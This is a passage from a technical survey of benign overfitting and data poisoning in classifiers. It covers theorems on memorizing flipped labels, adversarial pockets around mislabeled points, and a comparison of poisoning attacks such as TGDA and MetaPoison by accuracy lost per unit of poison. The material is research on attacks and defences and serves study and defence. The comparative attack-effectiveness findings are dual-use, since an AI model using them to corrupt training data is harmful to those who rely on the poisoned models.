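The model doesn't fit the wrong labels because of the training rule, not because it lacks capacity. With more coordinates than training points, a flat boundary can fit any set of labels, and a model trained to zero error would find one by giving the flipped points more weight. If each flipped point counts three times in the sum, its score becomes −176,000 + 300,000 = 124,000, more than seven standard deviations above zero, and the test margin falls to 10.5. Memorizing the 30 wrong labels therefore does slightly more harm than letting the correct labels outweigh them, though the test error is negligible either way.

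### When an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt

In the example, it doesn't matter which 30 labels the attacker flips, because the inputs are random and all look alike. Two theorems cover an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. In *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, Chatterji and Long (2020) study the maximum-margin classifier, the flat boundary that separates the training points by their given labels and lies as far as possible from the nearest point. Ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches this boundary if training continues long enough.

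Their inputs have the same form as above, a signal plus independent noise coordinates, although the noise need not be normal as long as extreme values are rare. The adversary decides how likely each input's label is to be flipped, subject to an average of at most η. It could flip every label in some chosen region, but it can't alter an input or add one. The theorem requires

$$p \ge C\max\{n\lVert\mu\rVert^2,\; n^2\ln(n/\delta)\}, \qquad \lVert\mu\rVert^2 \ge C\ln(n/\delta), \qquad \eta \le 1/C,$$

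with at least $C\ln(1/\delta)$ training points. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the classifier fits every label and its test error is at most

$$\eta + \exp\left(-c\,\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^4}{p}\right).$$

The η appears because the test labels are corrupted at the same rate as the training labels. The error measured against the true classes is at most the second term.

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, proved a counterpart for networks with one hidden layer of any width, trained by gradient descent with small steps from a small random start. The conditions on $n$, $p$, $\lVert\mu\rVert$ and η are the same, with a further restriction on the shape of the noise distribution. The network fits all the training labels, and its test error is at most

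$$\eta + 2\exp\left(-\frac{n\lVert\mu\rVert^4}{Cp}\right).$$

Neither paper gives a value for $C$; both require only that it be large enough. The theorems therefore guarantee that the model tolerates some constant share of corrupted labels, but they don't establish whether that share is 3% or 0.03%. With a failure probability δ of 5%, $n^2\ln(n/\delta)$ is about 9.9 million in the worked example, so a million coordinates are too few even if $C$ is 1. The example still works because all its quantities can be calculated directly. Its value of $n\lVert\mu\rVert^4/p$ is 40, close to 33, the square of the clean margin, so the exponent that Frei and colleagues found describes it well. The exponent in the earlier theorem lacks the factor $n$ and is only $0.04c$, which guarantees almost nothing.

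Both proofs must show that a few mislabeled points do not dominate training. Late in training, as the previous section showed, each mislabeled point affects the weights more than a clean one does. When all training points are nearly orthogonal, a step that lowers the loss on one point barely affects the others. Frei and colleagues show that the losses on all examples then shrink at roughly the same rate, so no point gains an outsized influence. The equal weights in the worked example are therefore a reasonable approximation to training.

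Chatterji and Long describe the uninformative coordinates as a kind of slack, which the classifier can use to fit wrong labels with limited harm to new predictions. Too much slack is also harmful. In their simulation with 100 training points and 5% flipped labels, 100 coordinates each agreed with the true class 70% of the time and the rest were noise. When they increased the total number of coordinates from 100 to 3,000, the training error stayed at zero, but the test error first fell and then rose as the noise coordinates began to outweigh the informative ones.

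The neural-network theorem is narrower than its title might suggest. In its setting, a flat boundary already separates the two classes well, so the theorem doesn't show that a network can learn a complicated boundary while also fitting wrong labels. Both theorems also prevent the attacker from changing the inputs, which rules out clustering the poisoned points or adding a common direction to them.

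### Three outcomes of training on flipped labels

Whether a network fits the wrong labels, and whether it still classifies well, depends on how strong the signal is relative to the noise. George, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss*, derived conditions for three outcomes. They scale every input to length 1, with γ the share of its squared length that comes from the signal. Their rule of thumb compares γ with one over the number of training points:

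- If γ is much larger, the signal dominates training. The network classifies new inputs correctly and never fits the flipped labels.
- If γ is smaller, but not too small, the network learns the signal and also fits each flipped point through its own noise. This is benign overfitting.
- If γ is smaller still, the network fits everything through noise and misclassifies at least a constant share of new inputs.

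The worked example can reproduce all three. With a million coordinates, γ is 200/1,000,200, or about 0.0002, and multiplying that by the 1,000 points gives 0.2. With 100,000 coordinates, the product is about 2. The last row of the table below keeps the million coordinates but weakens the signal.

| Coordinates | Squared signal length | Score of a flipped point | Test margin without flips | Test margin with 30 flips | Outcome |
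|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 812,000 | 5.8 | 5.5 | Flips fitted, test error negligible |
| 100,000 | 200 | −88,000 | 11.5 | 11.3 | Flips not fitted, test error negligible |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 995,300 | 0.16 | 0.15 | Flips fitted, test error about 44% |

In the last row, a classifier that knew μ would be wrong only 1.3% of the time. The 44% error would be almost the same if all the labels were correct, so the attacker has little to do with it. George and colleagues likewise prove that the harmful outcome can occur even when a perfect classifier exists, because the network fails to find it. A model that memorizes all its poisoned points can therefore be inaccurate for reasons other than the poisoning.

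Their analysis also describes how a flipped point can stop affecting training. With the hinge loss, a point has no effect once the network fits it by a sufficient margin. The clean points reach nearly zero loss first and then stay close to it. After that, the flipped points are either fitted or reach a state in which they activate no hidden unit, and from then on they produce no gradient and have no effect on the network.

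### How many dimensions real data has

All these benign results require many more coordinates than training points. George and colleagues' theorem covers the benign outcome for a range of γ that is empty unless the dimension exceeds roughly $n^2\ln n$. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, $n^2\ln n$ is about 27 billion, but each photograph has only 3,072 coordinates. Ignoring constants, photographs of that size would meet the condition only if the training set had at most about 30 of them.

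Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) studied lower dimensions in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*. The true class is always +1 and each training label is flipped with probability $\eta$, so the ideal classifier always predicts +1. They first considered one-dimensional inputs spread evenly over an interval. They proved that when a network with one hidden layer interpolates a large training set, its error on clean test inputs lies between constant multiples of $\eta^5$ and $\sqrt{\eta}$.

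The lower bound comes from chance runs of flipped labels. If five consecutive points are all labelled −1, the network must predict −1 throughout at least one of the gaps between them. Such runs are rare at low noise rates. At η = 3%, $\eta^5$ is about 2 in 100 million, while $\sqrt\eta$ is 17%, so the bounds leave a wide range for the actual error. Under a stronger assumption about where training ends, Kornowski and colleagues proved that the overfitting is tempered, with the error growing in proportion to η, as it does for the nearest-neighbour rule.

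Kornowski and colleagues proved that when the inputs instead lie evenly on a sphere in very high dimension, the error falls exponentially towards zero as the dimension grows. In their experiments at dimensions in between, overfitting shifted gradually from tempered to benign. Mallinar and colleagues had earlier run experiments in ten dimensions and found an error almost proportional to the noise rate. The proof of benign overfitting depends on bias terms, which are constants added to each hidden unit's input. Kornowski and colleagues show that without these terms, overfitting can be catastrophic even on this task.

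More data doesn't solve the problem if the dimension stays fixed. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* concerns functions that fit every noisy label and are nearly as smooth as any such function can be. Smoothness here means having small derivatives, as measured by a Sobolev norm. For a certain range of these norms, the functions' error stays at least a constant amount above the best possible error, however large the training set is.

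The proof shows that a smooth fit leaves damage behind because a smooth function that passes through a wrong value must stay close to it over some neighbourhood. As the training set grows, these neighbourhoods shrink, but the number of noisy points grows in proportion, so the total affected volume stays roughly the same. In the earlier calculation, each isolated poisoned point therefore spoils a share $q$ of the test inputs that is proportional to $1/n$. The added error is then roughly proportional to the share of poisoned points, so a small share does only limited damage.

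This guarantee is weaker for rougher functions. If a function's norm may be up to $g$ times the minimum, the lower bound shrinks as $g$ grows. In three dimensions, with derivatives up to second order and the most common choice of norm, it shrinks as $1/g^6$, so doubling the allowed norm divides the bound by 64. The theorem doesn't establish whether neural networks learn functions smooth enough for it to apply.

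In other respects, the high-dimensional result holds more broadly than earlier proofs showed. For linear classifiers with flipped labels, those proofs required noise coordinates without extreme values, inputs of nearly equal length, and a weak signal, with $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ well below $p/n$. Hashimoto and colleagues removed these restrictions. Near-orthogonality is enough for their proofs, the inputs can differ in length, and the signal can be strong, although the error bound changes form as the signal grows. The worked example has a squared signal of 200, which is below $p/n$ = 1,000 with a million coordinates but above $p/n$ = 100 with 100,000 coordinates. The second setting therefore falls in the strong-signal range, where earlier work had left the noisy case open.

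The theorem still needs many dimensions. If the noise coordinates are only known to have bounded fourth moments, the number of dimensions $p$ must exceed a constant times $n^2/\delta$. Correlated coordinates add fewer effective dimensions than independent ones. If ten directions carry nearly all the variation in the inputs, the data behave as if they had about ten dimensions, regardless of the number of coordinates. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so image data probably fall further short of the theorem's requirement than their pixel counts imply.

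The number of parameters relative to training examples also matters. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, observed that a ResNet overfitted benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, which has about 25 times as many training images. They attributed the difference to mild overparameterization, where the parameters don't greatly outnumber the training examples. They proved that label noise can turn benign overfitting harmful in that setting, and control experiments with ResNets supported their explanation.

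### The pocket around a memorized label

A memorized wrong label can be harmless on ordinary test inputs but still give an attacker a way to cause errors later. The model predicts the wrong class in a region, or pocket, around the mislabeled point. If an ordinary input lies just outside this pocket, an attacker can push it inside with a small change. Researchers measure this vulnerability with adversarial error, the share of inputs for which some change of at most a given size produces a wrong prediction.

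Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that pockets can expose nearly all inputs. Suppose the data fall into $K$ clumps of radius ρ, equally common and each containing a single class. Random flips at rate η will put at least one wrong label in every clump, with probability $1-\delta$, if

$$n \ge \frac{K}{\eta}\ln\frac{K}{\delta}.$$

Every input in a clump is then within 2ρ of a mislabeled training point. If the model fits all its training labels, an attacker can cause an error on any of these inputs by moving it to that point. With 100 clumps, 1% noise and δ = 5%, the formula gives a required training set of about 76,000 points, of which 760 are mislabeled. The pockets can be as small as single points, in which case the ordinary test error is zero and the adversarial error is 100%.

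Their paper also contains an artificial problem in which memorizing wrong labels reduces robustness, while outvoting them preserves it. A restricted family of classifiers cannot fit the flipped labels, and its best member has zero test error and zero adversarial error. A more flexible family includes classifiers that fit every label and still have zero test error, but all of these have an adversarial error of at least 10%.

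In experiments on MNIST and other data, Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarial error increased with label noise in networks that had fitted all their labels. They also found wrong labels in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets. Correcting these would not make networks robust, because networks trained on clean labels are vulnerable too. Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of that vulnerability to the overly simple boundaries that standard training favours.

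In the worked example, most of the lost robustness comes from the noise coordinates that the classifier absorbs from all 1,000 points, clean and flipped. A typical input has length 1,000, and the shortest change that carries it across the boundary has length 5.5. That length would be 5.8 if no labels were flipped, and 14.1, the length of μ, if the boundary were perfect. Moving an input straight towards a flipped point of the same class is a much less efficient attack, because the prediction changes only after a distance of about 266, 19% of the way there.

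### A law with very large sample sizes

The assumption of tidy, single-class clumps is hard to justify for real data. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed it. Choose any bounded region that contains a share $s$ of all inputs, and let $N$ be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If labels are flipped at random at rate η and

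$$n \ge \frac{8N}{s\eta}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits the training set has an adversarial error of at least $s/4$ for changes of size ρ. The law holds for any model and any training method. With $N$ = 100, $s$ = 1, η = 1% and δ = 5%, it takes about 664,000 training points to guarantee an adversarial error of 25%.

But $N$ is usually enormous because it grows exponentially with the dimension, unless the inputs occupy a much smaller part of the space. For MNIST and changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the law would require more than $10^{784}$ training images. In experiments with 50,000 training images, adversarial error already rises with label noise.

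A better proof of the same general kind cannot close the gap, because Paleka and Sanyal describe a case where some classifier can fit $1.01^d$ noisy training points and remain robust almost everywhere. Their data is spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and the noisy points are so far apart that the pockets around them cover almost none of it. For $d$ = 3,072, the dimension of CIFAR-10, $1.01^d$ is about 19 trillion.

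Since robust fits can exist, the vulnerability seen in experiments must depend on which fit training produces. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with inputs that all lie on a horizontal line. A classifier could give each mislabeled point either a tiny interval of its own or a T-shaped region, whose narrow stem touches the line at that point and whose wide bar extends above it. Both classifiers make almost no errors on the line. With the T-shaped regions, however, a slight upward push moves any input beneath a bar into the wrong class. A network that behaves like this would keep its accuracy on ordinary inputs, as the buffer requires, but would be easy to attack with slightly unnatural ones. The T is only an illustration, and Paleka and Sanyal conjecture, but do not prove, that networks with one hidden layer must lose robustness when they fit noise.

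### Chosen, random and human errors

An attacker who wants to create pockets gains little from choosing where to put them. Paleka and Sanyal compare a poisoner, who chooses where to insert wrongly labeled points, with random label flips at the same rate. The random flips cause at least half the poisoner's adversarial error if their training set is larger by a logarithmic factor and the later changes to inputs can be twice as large. In the example with 100 clumps, a poisoner needs 100 wrong labels, one per clump, while random flips need about 760 to hit every clump. Their result applies only to adversarial error, so it doesn't limit how much accuracy a poisoner can destroy on unaltered inputs by clustering the poisoned points.

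Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks until they fitted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 labeled by human annotators. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. On both data sets, the networks were more robust than ones trained with the same share of randomly flipped labels. The CIFAR-10 network was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

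Human labeling errors probably do less harm than evenly spread ones because people mislabel unusual images, which have few others near them. On CIFAR-10, the images that annotators got wrong had higher memorization scores than average. Paleka and Sanyal construct a distribution in which half the inputs fall into a few common groups and half into many rare ones. If wrong labels are spread evenly over both halves, any model that fits them is open to attack on a sizeable share of inputs. The same number of wrong labels confined to the rare groups can leave almost all inputs safe. An attacker has no reason to confine them to those groups, so robustness to human error is weak evidence of robustness to poisoning.

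### Training against small changes

Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to mislead it, makes these pockets harder to form. Sanyal and colleagues examined the training errors of such models by hand and found that the models had failed to fit some wrong labels and also some correctly labeled but unusual images. The failure on unusual images partly explains the models' lower accuracy on ordinary test inputs. A model that must predict the same class throughout a neighborhood of each training point has difficulty making an exception for one point, whether that point is mislabeled or just unusual.

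Later theoretical work disagrees on whether an overfitted model can be robust. According to *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), fitting noise can make adversarial risk grow without limit, even when the true function is robust and the ordinary error looks benign. The fitted function becomes so steep that a tiny change in the input can change the output a lot.

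Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, reach a more favourable conclusion for models trained adversarially. They analyse a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how much weight to give each one. One patch carries the signal and the others contain noise. If the signal is strong enough for the number of training examples, and the allowed change τ is moderate, the trained model fits the altered training data and its error on altered test inputs is at most

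$$\exp\left(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\left(1 - \frac{\tau}{\lVert\mu\rVert}\right)^2\right),$$

where $d$ is the dimension of a patch and SNR is the ratio of signal to noise. A change half the length of the signal cuts the exponent to a quarter. Once τ reaches the full length of the signal, no classifier can have an error below 25% on altered inputs.

The experiments on synthetic data used up to 22 training examples. The same dependence on signal strength and sample size appeared on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with noise added to the images. But every label in the paper's model is correct, so "overfitting" means fitting the noise in the inputs. The result doesn't show whether an adversarially trained transformer could memorize flipped labels without creating pockets around them.

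## How much test error memorized poisons cause

Theorems on benign overfitting describe conditions under which memorized wrong labels do almost no harm, but real training sets rarely meet them, so measuring how much accuracy a network loses takes experiments. The results of these experiments are easier to compare as a damage ratio, which is the percentage points of test accuracy lost divided by the percentage of training data that is poisoned. A model that loses 3 points when 3% of its training data is poisoned has a damage ratio of 1.

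### The nearest-neighbour yardstick

The one-neighbour rule gives each input the label of the closest training point. It memorizes every label, because each training point is its own closest neighbour. Suppose two classes are separated well enough that the rule makes no errors when all labels are correct, and an attacker then flips a random fraction ε of the labels. A test input gets the wrong class only if its closest neighbour has a flipped label, which has probability ε, so the damage ratio is 1 at any noise rate.

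A rule can instead take a majority vote among the $k$ closest training points. It then errs only if more than half of those $k$ labels are wrong, which has probability

$$\sum_{j>k/2}\binom{k}{j}\,\varepsilon^{j}(1-\varepsilon)^{k-j}.$$

| Neighbours voting | Test error, 3% flipped | Damage ratio | Test error, 20% flipped | Damage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 0.09 | 10.4% | 0.52 |
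| 5 | 0.026% | 0.009 | 5.8% | 0.29 |
| 11 | 0.00003% | 0.00001 | 1.2% | 0.06 |

With 11 neighbours and 3% flipped labels, the error is about 3 in 10 million, or 100,000 times lower than with one neighbour. But this rule memorizes almost nothing. When it classifies the training points themselves, it reproduces only about 5 in a million flipped labels, because the neighbours outvote the rest. A low damage ratio can therefore mean that a model did not memorize the poisons. With more than one neighbour, the ratio also rises with the noise rate, so a ratio measured under heavy noise may overstate the damage from a small attack.

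The ratio of 1 for the one-neighbour rule is an average over random flips, and an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can exceed it. Each training point determines the prediction for every input in its cell, the region closer to it than to any other training point, and some cells contain many more test inputs than others. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 training points have equally large cells that together contain half of all test inputs. Flipping 30 labels at random causes errors on 3% of test inputs on average, but flipping the labels of 30 of those 100 points causes errors on 15%, a damage ratio of 5.

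An attacker who can also add inputs may do far more damage. In the earlier example with 1,000 training points and a million coordinates, two inputs are typically about 1,414 apart, but each is only about 1,000 from the centre of its class, and the two centres are only 28 apart. A single poisoned point at the centre of class +1, labeled −1, is therefore the closest neighbour of practically every test input from either class. The rule then predicts −1 for everything, and its accuracy drops by 50 percentage points to 50%. With one poisoned point per 1,000 clean points, that is a damage ratio of 500.

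A filter would easily catch this point, since its length is 14 and ordinary inputs have length 1,000. But it is an isolated poison, and the rule memorizes it exactly. The fourth premise of the buffer argument, that few test inputs lie near any bad point, fails here. The same point would hardly affect the summed classifier from that example, because it would subtract only one $\mu$ from a total of 940.

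### Three kinds of overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify training methods by what happens to their test error as the training set grows. Let $R_n$ be a method's expected error after training on $n$ examples, $R^*$ the lowest error that any classifier could achieve, and $K$ the number of equally common classes. The three cases are:

- Benign: $R_n$ approaches $R^*$.
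- Tempered: $R_n$ approaches a value above $R^*$ but below $1 - 1/K$, the error of random guessing.
- Catastrophic: $R_n$ approaches $1 - 1/K$.

In regression, the error has no upper limit, so catastrophic means that the error grows to infinity. The curves from the five-point example illustrate two of these cases. With noisy data, joining neighbouring points with straight segments is tempered, while fitting a polynomial through every point is catastrophic.

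A tempered rule's remaining error can be large or small. The one-neighbour rule and the 11-neighbour vote are both tempered, although their errors at 3% noise differ by a factor of 100,000. A vote becomes benign only if it includes more neighbours as the data grow, for example in proportion to $\log n$.

The taxonomy describes what happens as the training set grows toward infinity, and overfitting can look milder with a finite training set. Kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel is catastrophic in theory, but Mallinar and colleagues saw no sign of this in simulations on a 1,000-dimensional sphere with up to a million training examples.

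Kernel regression predicts a value at a new input from a weighted combination of its similarities to the training points, and very wide networks behave like it under certain conditions. Its behaviour depends on the kernel's eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, which measure how readily it fits each of a series of patterns. For labels with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, Mallinar and colleagues start from an approximate formula for the test error. Once there is enough data to learn the true function, the formula reduces to

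$$\frac{n}{n - \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i^2}\;\sigma^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully the method has learned pattern $i$. Fitting more patterns fully makes the denominator smaller and amplifies the noise. If the eigenvalues fall as $i^{-\alpha}$ with α above 1, the sum approaches $n(\alpha-1)/\alpha$ and the error approaches $\alpha\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma^2$ is unavoidable when the test values are noisy too, memorizing the noise adds $(\alpha-1)\sigma^2$.

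For the Laplace kernel, a common choice, α is $(d+1)/d$ on data with $d$ dimensions, so the added error is $\sigma^2/d$. In ten dimensions, memorization adds a tenth of the noise variance. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power of $i$, which makes the error grow without limit. Adding a ridge term, a penalty that stops the method from fitting the data exactly, makes the fit benign. The formula relies on approximations from statistical physics, but simulations closely matched it.

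### Noise profiles of trained networks

Mallinar and colleagues plotted noise profiles to find out which kind of overfitting neural networks show. A noise profile plots the error on correctly labeled test data against the share of flipped training labels, in the limit of a very large training set. They estimated this limit by drawing a curve for each of several training-set sizes and seeing where the curves settled. With two classes, a benign method's test error would fall towards zero as data are added, at every noise rate below 50%. A tempered method's test error rises with the noise and stops improving as data are added.

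Their main test used CIFAR-10 photographs of four kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, labeled only "animal" or "vehicle". They flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels and trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width, until it fit all the labels. Test error rose with the flip rate, and more data did not remove it. The ten-class version of CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

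Mallinar and colleagues observed that the profiles for classification all seem to approach straight lines with a slope of one. On such a line, flipping 3% of the labels lowers accuracy by 3 points and flipping 20% lowers it by 20 points, the same as for the one-neighbour rule. They describe this slope as unexplained, since many other shapes were possible. In kernel regression, error also rises in proportion to the noise, but usually with a slope below one.

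Memorizing wrong labels can cause test errors even when the task is simple. In one test, the inputs lay on a sphere in ten dimensions and the true class was always the same. A network with three hidden layers, trained to fit every label, made errors on new inputs when a few training labels were wrong. The errors persisted with training sets of up to 360,000 examples.

Wide ResNets trained with early stopping to classify photographs of house numbers as 0 or 1 approached zero test error as the training set grew, even with substantial noise. When the same networks were trained to interpolation, their test error settled at a level that rose roughly linearly with the amount of noise. Mallinar and colleagues chose the stopping point by cross-validation, testing candidate stopping times on data held out from training. On MNIST, with odd and even digits as the two classes, stopping after a single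 pass through the data had the same effect.

A regression experiment on a small sphere reproduced the two phases of training that Arpit and colleagues had seen in classifiers. The test error fell almost to its minimum, then rose as the network fitted the noise. It stopped rising at the same level for different large training sets.

In these results, interpolating networks fall near the memorizing end of the nearest-neighbour table and early-stopped ones near the voting end. This is evidence against the claim that memorizing poisons adds almost no test error, though at 1% poison a slope of one still adds only 1 percentage point. The data sets were of moderate size, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether overfitting in interpolating networks could be benign or catastrophic in other settings.

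### Proofs for networks that fit every label

Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, proved that certain deep networks behave this way. Their networks have at least 16 layers, weights of 0 or 1, and units that switch on or off at a threshold. The true labels come from a smaller "teacher" network of the same kind. They analysed two ways of choosing a network that are simpler than gradient descent. The first is to pick the smallest network that fits every noisy label, and the second is to pick at random from all networks of a given shape that fit them. The proof requires a training set larger than roughly the square of the number of input coordinates, but small enough that the same input rarely appears twice.

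If each label flips independently with probability ε, the error measured against equally noisy test labels approaches $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, the chance that exactly one of two independent labels is wrong. This corresponds to an error of ε on correct test labels, so the damage ratio is 1, as for the one-neighbour rule.

If the flips can depend on the input, so that an adversary could concentrate them in chosen regions, the proof gives only an upper limit of

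$$1 - 2^{-H(\varepsilon)}, \qquad H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon).$$

The limit on test error comes from comparing two amounts of information. Recording which of $N$ labels are wrong takes about $N H(\varepsilon)$ bits, so a network that reproduces the teacher and also stores this record needs only about $N H(\varepsilon)$ extra one-bit weights. A network with error $L$ on new data would match all $N$ training labels by luck with probability $(1-L)^N$, so choosing one that does match takes about $N\log_2\frac{1}{1-L}$ bits of information about the training set. The smallest interpolating network has room for at most $N H(\varepsilon)$ bits of such information, and setting the two amounts equal gives the limit on $L$.

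With 3% of labels flipped, $H(\varepsilon)$ is 0.194 and the limit is 12.6%, compared with 5.8% for independent flips. Both figures are for noisy test labels. On correct labels, the error under arbitrary flips could be as high as 15.6%, a damage ratio of about 5. The proof doesn't show that any pattern of flips does this much damage.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider an explicit adversary and networks with ordinary continuous weights. The adversary sees all $n$ training inputs and can change the labels of up to $m$ of them, each by a limited amount, but cannot add or alter inputs. The learner picks parameters uniformly at random from all networks of width $W$ and depth $D$ that fit the corrupted labels to within a small tolerance. Nobody trains networks this way, but Madhow and Wang chose it to separate the effect of a network's architecture from that of its training algorithm.

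The main assumption is that a much smaller network, with width $w$ and depth $d$, already matches the true function closely. The proof adds narrow bumps to this network, each of which corrects the output at one corrupted point and is zero at all other training points. The resulting network fits every label and is still fairly small. A large volume of the big network's parameter settings computes the same function as this small network, because many of the remaining weights can take any value without changing the output. If the training set is large enough, these settings far outnumber those that fit the data but predict badly, so a random choice among all settings that fit the data is very likely to predict well. The bumps are used only in the proof, and the chosen network need not contain anything like them.

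The share of inputs on which the chosen network is wrong by more than the tolerance is then, with high probability, at most about

$$\frac{W(wD + m)}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The big network must be wide enough to memorize $m/D$ points per layer, its weights must be allowed to grow large, and the inputs must not bunch together too tightly along one coordinate. If the adversary corrupts a constant share ε of the labels, the bound comes to roughly $W\varepsilon$ for a suitable depth and training-set size.

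Madhow and Wang call this a "risk floor", but it is an upper limit on the error, so the actual error can be lower. The limit is also loose, because for a network of width 100 with 1% corrupted labels, $W\varepsilon$ is already 1, which allows an error on every input. It holds for a range of training-set sizes and eventually grows with $\log n$. For real networks, the proof shows that memorizing adversarial labels and predicting well are compatible in principle, but experiments are still needed to measure how much accuracy is lost.

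### Thirty percent of the cats

Average accuracy doesn't show which examples a model gets wrong. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, labeled all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs as "animal" or "object", then flipped the labels of 30% of the cats to "object". Cats make up a tenth of the data, so only 3% of all labels were wrong. The researchers trained a Wide ResNet until it fitted every label.

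On the test set, the network classified roughly 30% of the cats as objects, but its classification of other animals was largely unaffected. It had never received the label "cat", so it must have learned to distinguish cats without it. Nakkiran and Bansal report similar behavior in essentially any good architecture trained to interpolation.

The results match the one-neighbour rule. The attack flipped the labels of 1,500 of the 5,000 training cats, and about 300 of the 1,000 test cats were misclassified. Each flipped label caused an average of about 0.2 test errors, which is also the ratio of the 10,000 test images to the 50,000 training images. Poisoning 3% of the training set lowered overall accuracy by about 3 percentage points. An 11-neighbour vote among cats would have misclassified only about 8% of the test cats, and a network that followed the majority label for cats would have classified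 them all correctly.

Nakkiran and Bansal propose a general principle behind this result. Take any test $T(x, \hat y)$ that depends on an input and the predicted label, such as whether a cat has been called an object. For a large family of such tests, the average value is about the same on training and test data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\,[T(x, \hat y)] \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\,[T(x, \hat y)].$$

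An interpolating network reproduces its training labels exactly, including the noisy ones, so its predictions on new inputs should show the same pattern of noise. It behaves as if it picked a label at random from those of similar training inputs, instead of using the most common one. Nakkiran and Bansal proved a version of this for the one-nearest-neighbour rule, and they take the result to suggest that some form of locality is responsible. For networks, this is still a conjecture with experimental support.

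Under a second conjecture, two networks of the same type trained on separate samples from the same noisy distribution should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with noisy test labels. For the cats, that would be $0.7^2 + 0.3^2$, or 58% of the time. If both networks misclassified the same odd-looking 30%, they would agree on every cat. The conjecture therefore implies that the errors depend on which training cats had flipped labels, as they would if each flipped cat caused errors on the test cats most similar to it.

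This means that the damage stays within the group the attacker corrupted, so dogs and deer are safe, but it extends to new cats, which the network mislabels at about the rate at which cat labels were flipped in training. "Near the bad point" therefore has to mean near in the network's own representation, where every flipped cat has many test cats around it. Because the experiment flipped only cat labels, 30% of them, it doesn't directly show what would happen if 3% of labels were flipped evenly across all classes.

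### Accuracy lost per unit of poison

Random flips are a weak attack, since the attacker could instead search for the most harmful points. In the best-known success, reported in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt and colleagues raised the test error of a linear classifier of IMDB film reviews from 12% to 23% by adding 3% poison. An 11-point increase from 3% poison is a damage ratio of 3.7.

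For neural networks, the most useful comparison comes from Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They added poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean training data, retrained each model from scratch and measured the drop in accuracy. In most of these attacks, the attacker knows the training data, the model and the training procedure, but not the test data. The methods were:

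- Label flipping gives added examples wrong labels according to a fixed rule, with no optimization.
- Min-max, from the paper by Steinhardt and colleagues, looks for the points that the model being trained fits worst. Lu and colleagues also tested an improved version.
- The back-gradient attack, which Muñoz-González and colleagues introduced in 2017, estimates how moving a poisoned point would change the trained model by tracing a few training steps.
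- MetaPoison also traces a few training steps, but averages over many models. Its inventors designed it for targeted attacks.
- Total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), the new method in the paper, alternates between training the model and improving the poisons, and each improvement takes into account how the model's parameters would respond.

The table gives damage ratios, which are the drops in accuracy divided by 3.

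| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Label flipping | Strongest earlier attack | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 0.51 | 0.93 (improved min-max) | 0.93 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 0.02 | 0.12 (back-gradient) | 0.50 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.003 | 0.03 (back-gradient) | 0.37 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 69.44% | 0.15 | 0.38 (MetaPoison) | 1.43 |
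| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.05 | 0.68 (MetaPoison) | 1.85 |

Most of these ratios are below 1, so the attacks did less damage than random flips would do to a one-neighbour rule. The original min-max attack even left the convolutional network on MNIST 0.42 points more accurate. Only TGDA on CIFAR-10 had a ratio above 1. It lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.95% to 89.41%, which roughly doubled its errors.

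The attacks also took a long time to compute. On the MNIST convolutional network, the back-gradient attack ran for 2,153 hours, or about 90 days, and lowered accuracy by 0.09 points. TGDA took 75 hours on the same network and 162 hours on ResNet-18. It is faster because one generator network produces all the poisoned points together, while most earlier methods optimize them one at a time.

On MNIST, more capable models lost less accuracy. Under the TGDA attack, the damage ratio fell from 0.93 for logistic regression to 0.37 for the convolutional network, which fits the idea that spare capacity protects a model. On CIFAR-10, however, ResNet-18 lost more than the small convolutional network. The models also differ in architecture and clean accuracy, so neither comparison isolates the effect of capacity.

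### Why most attacks did so little damage

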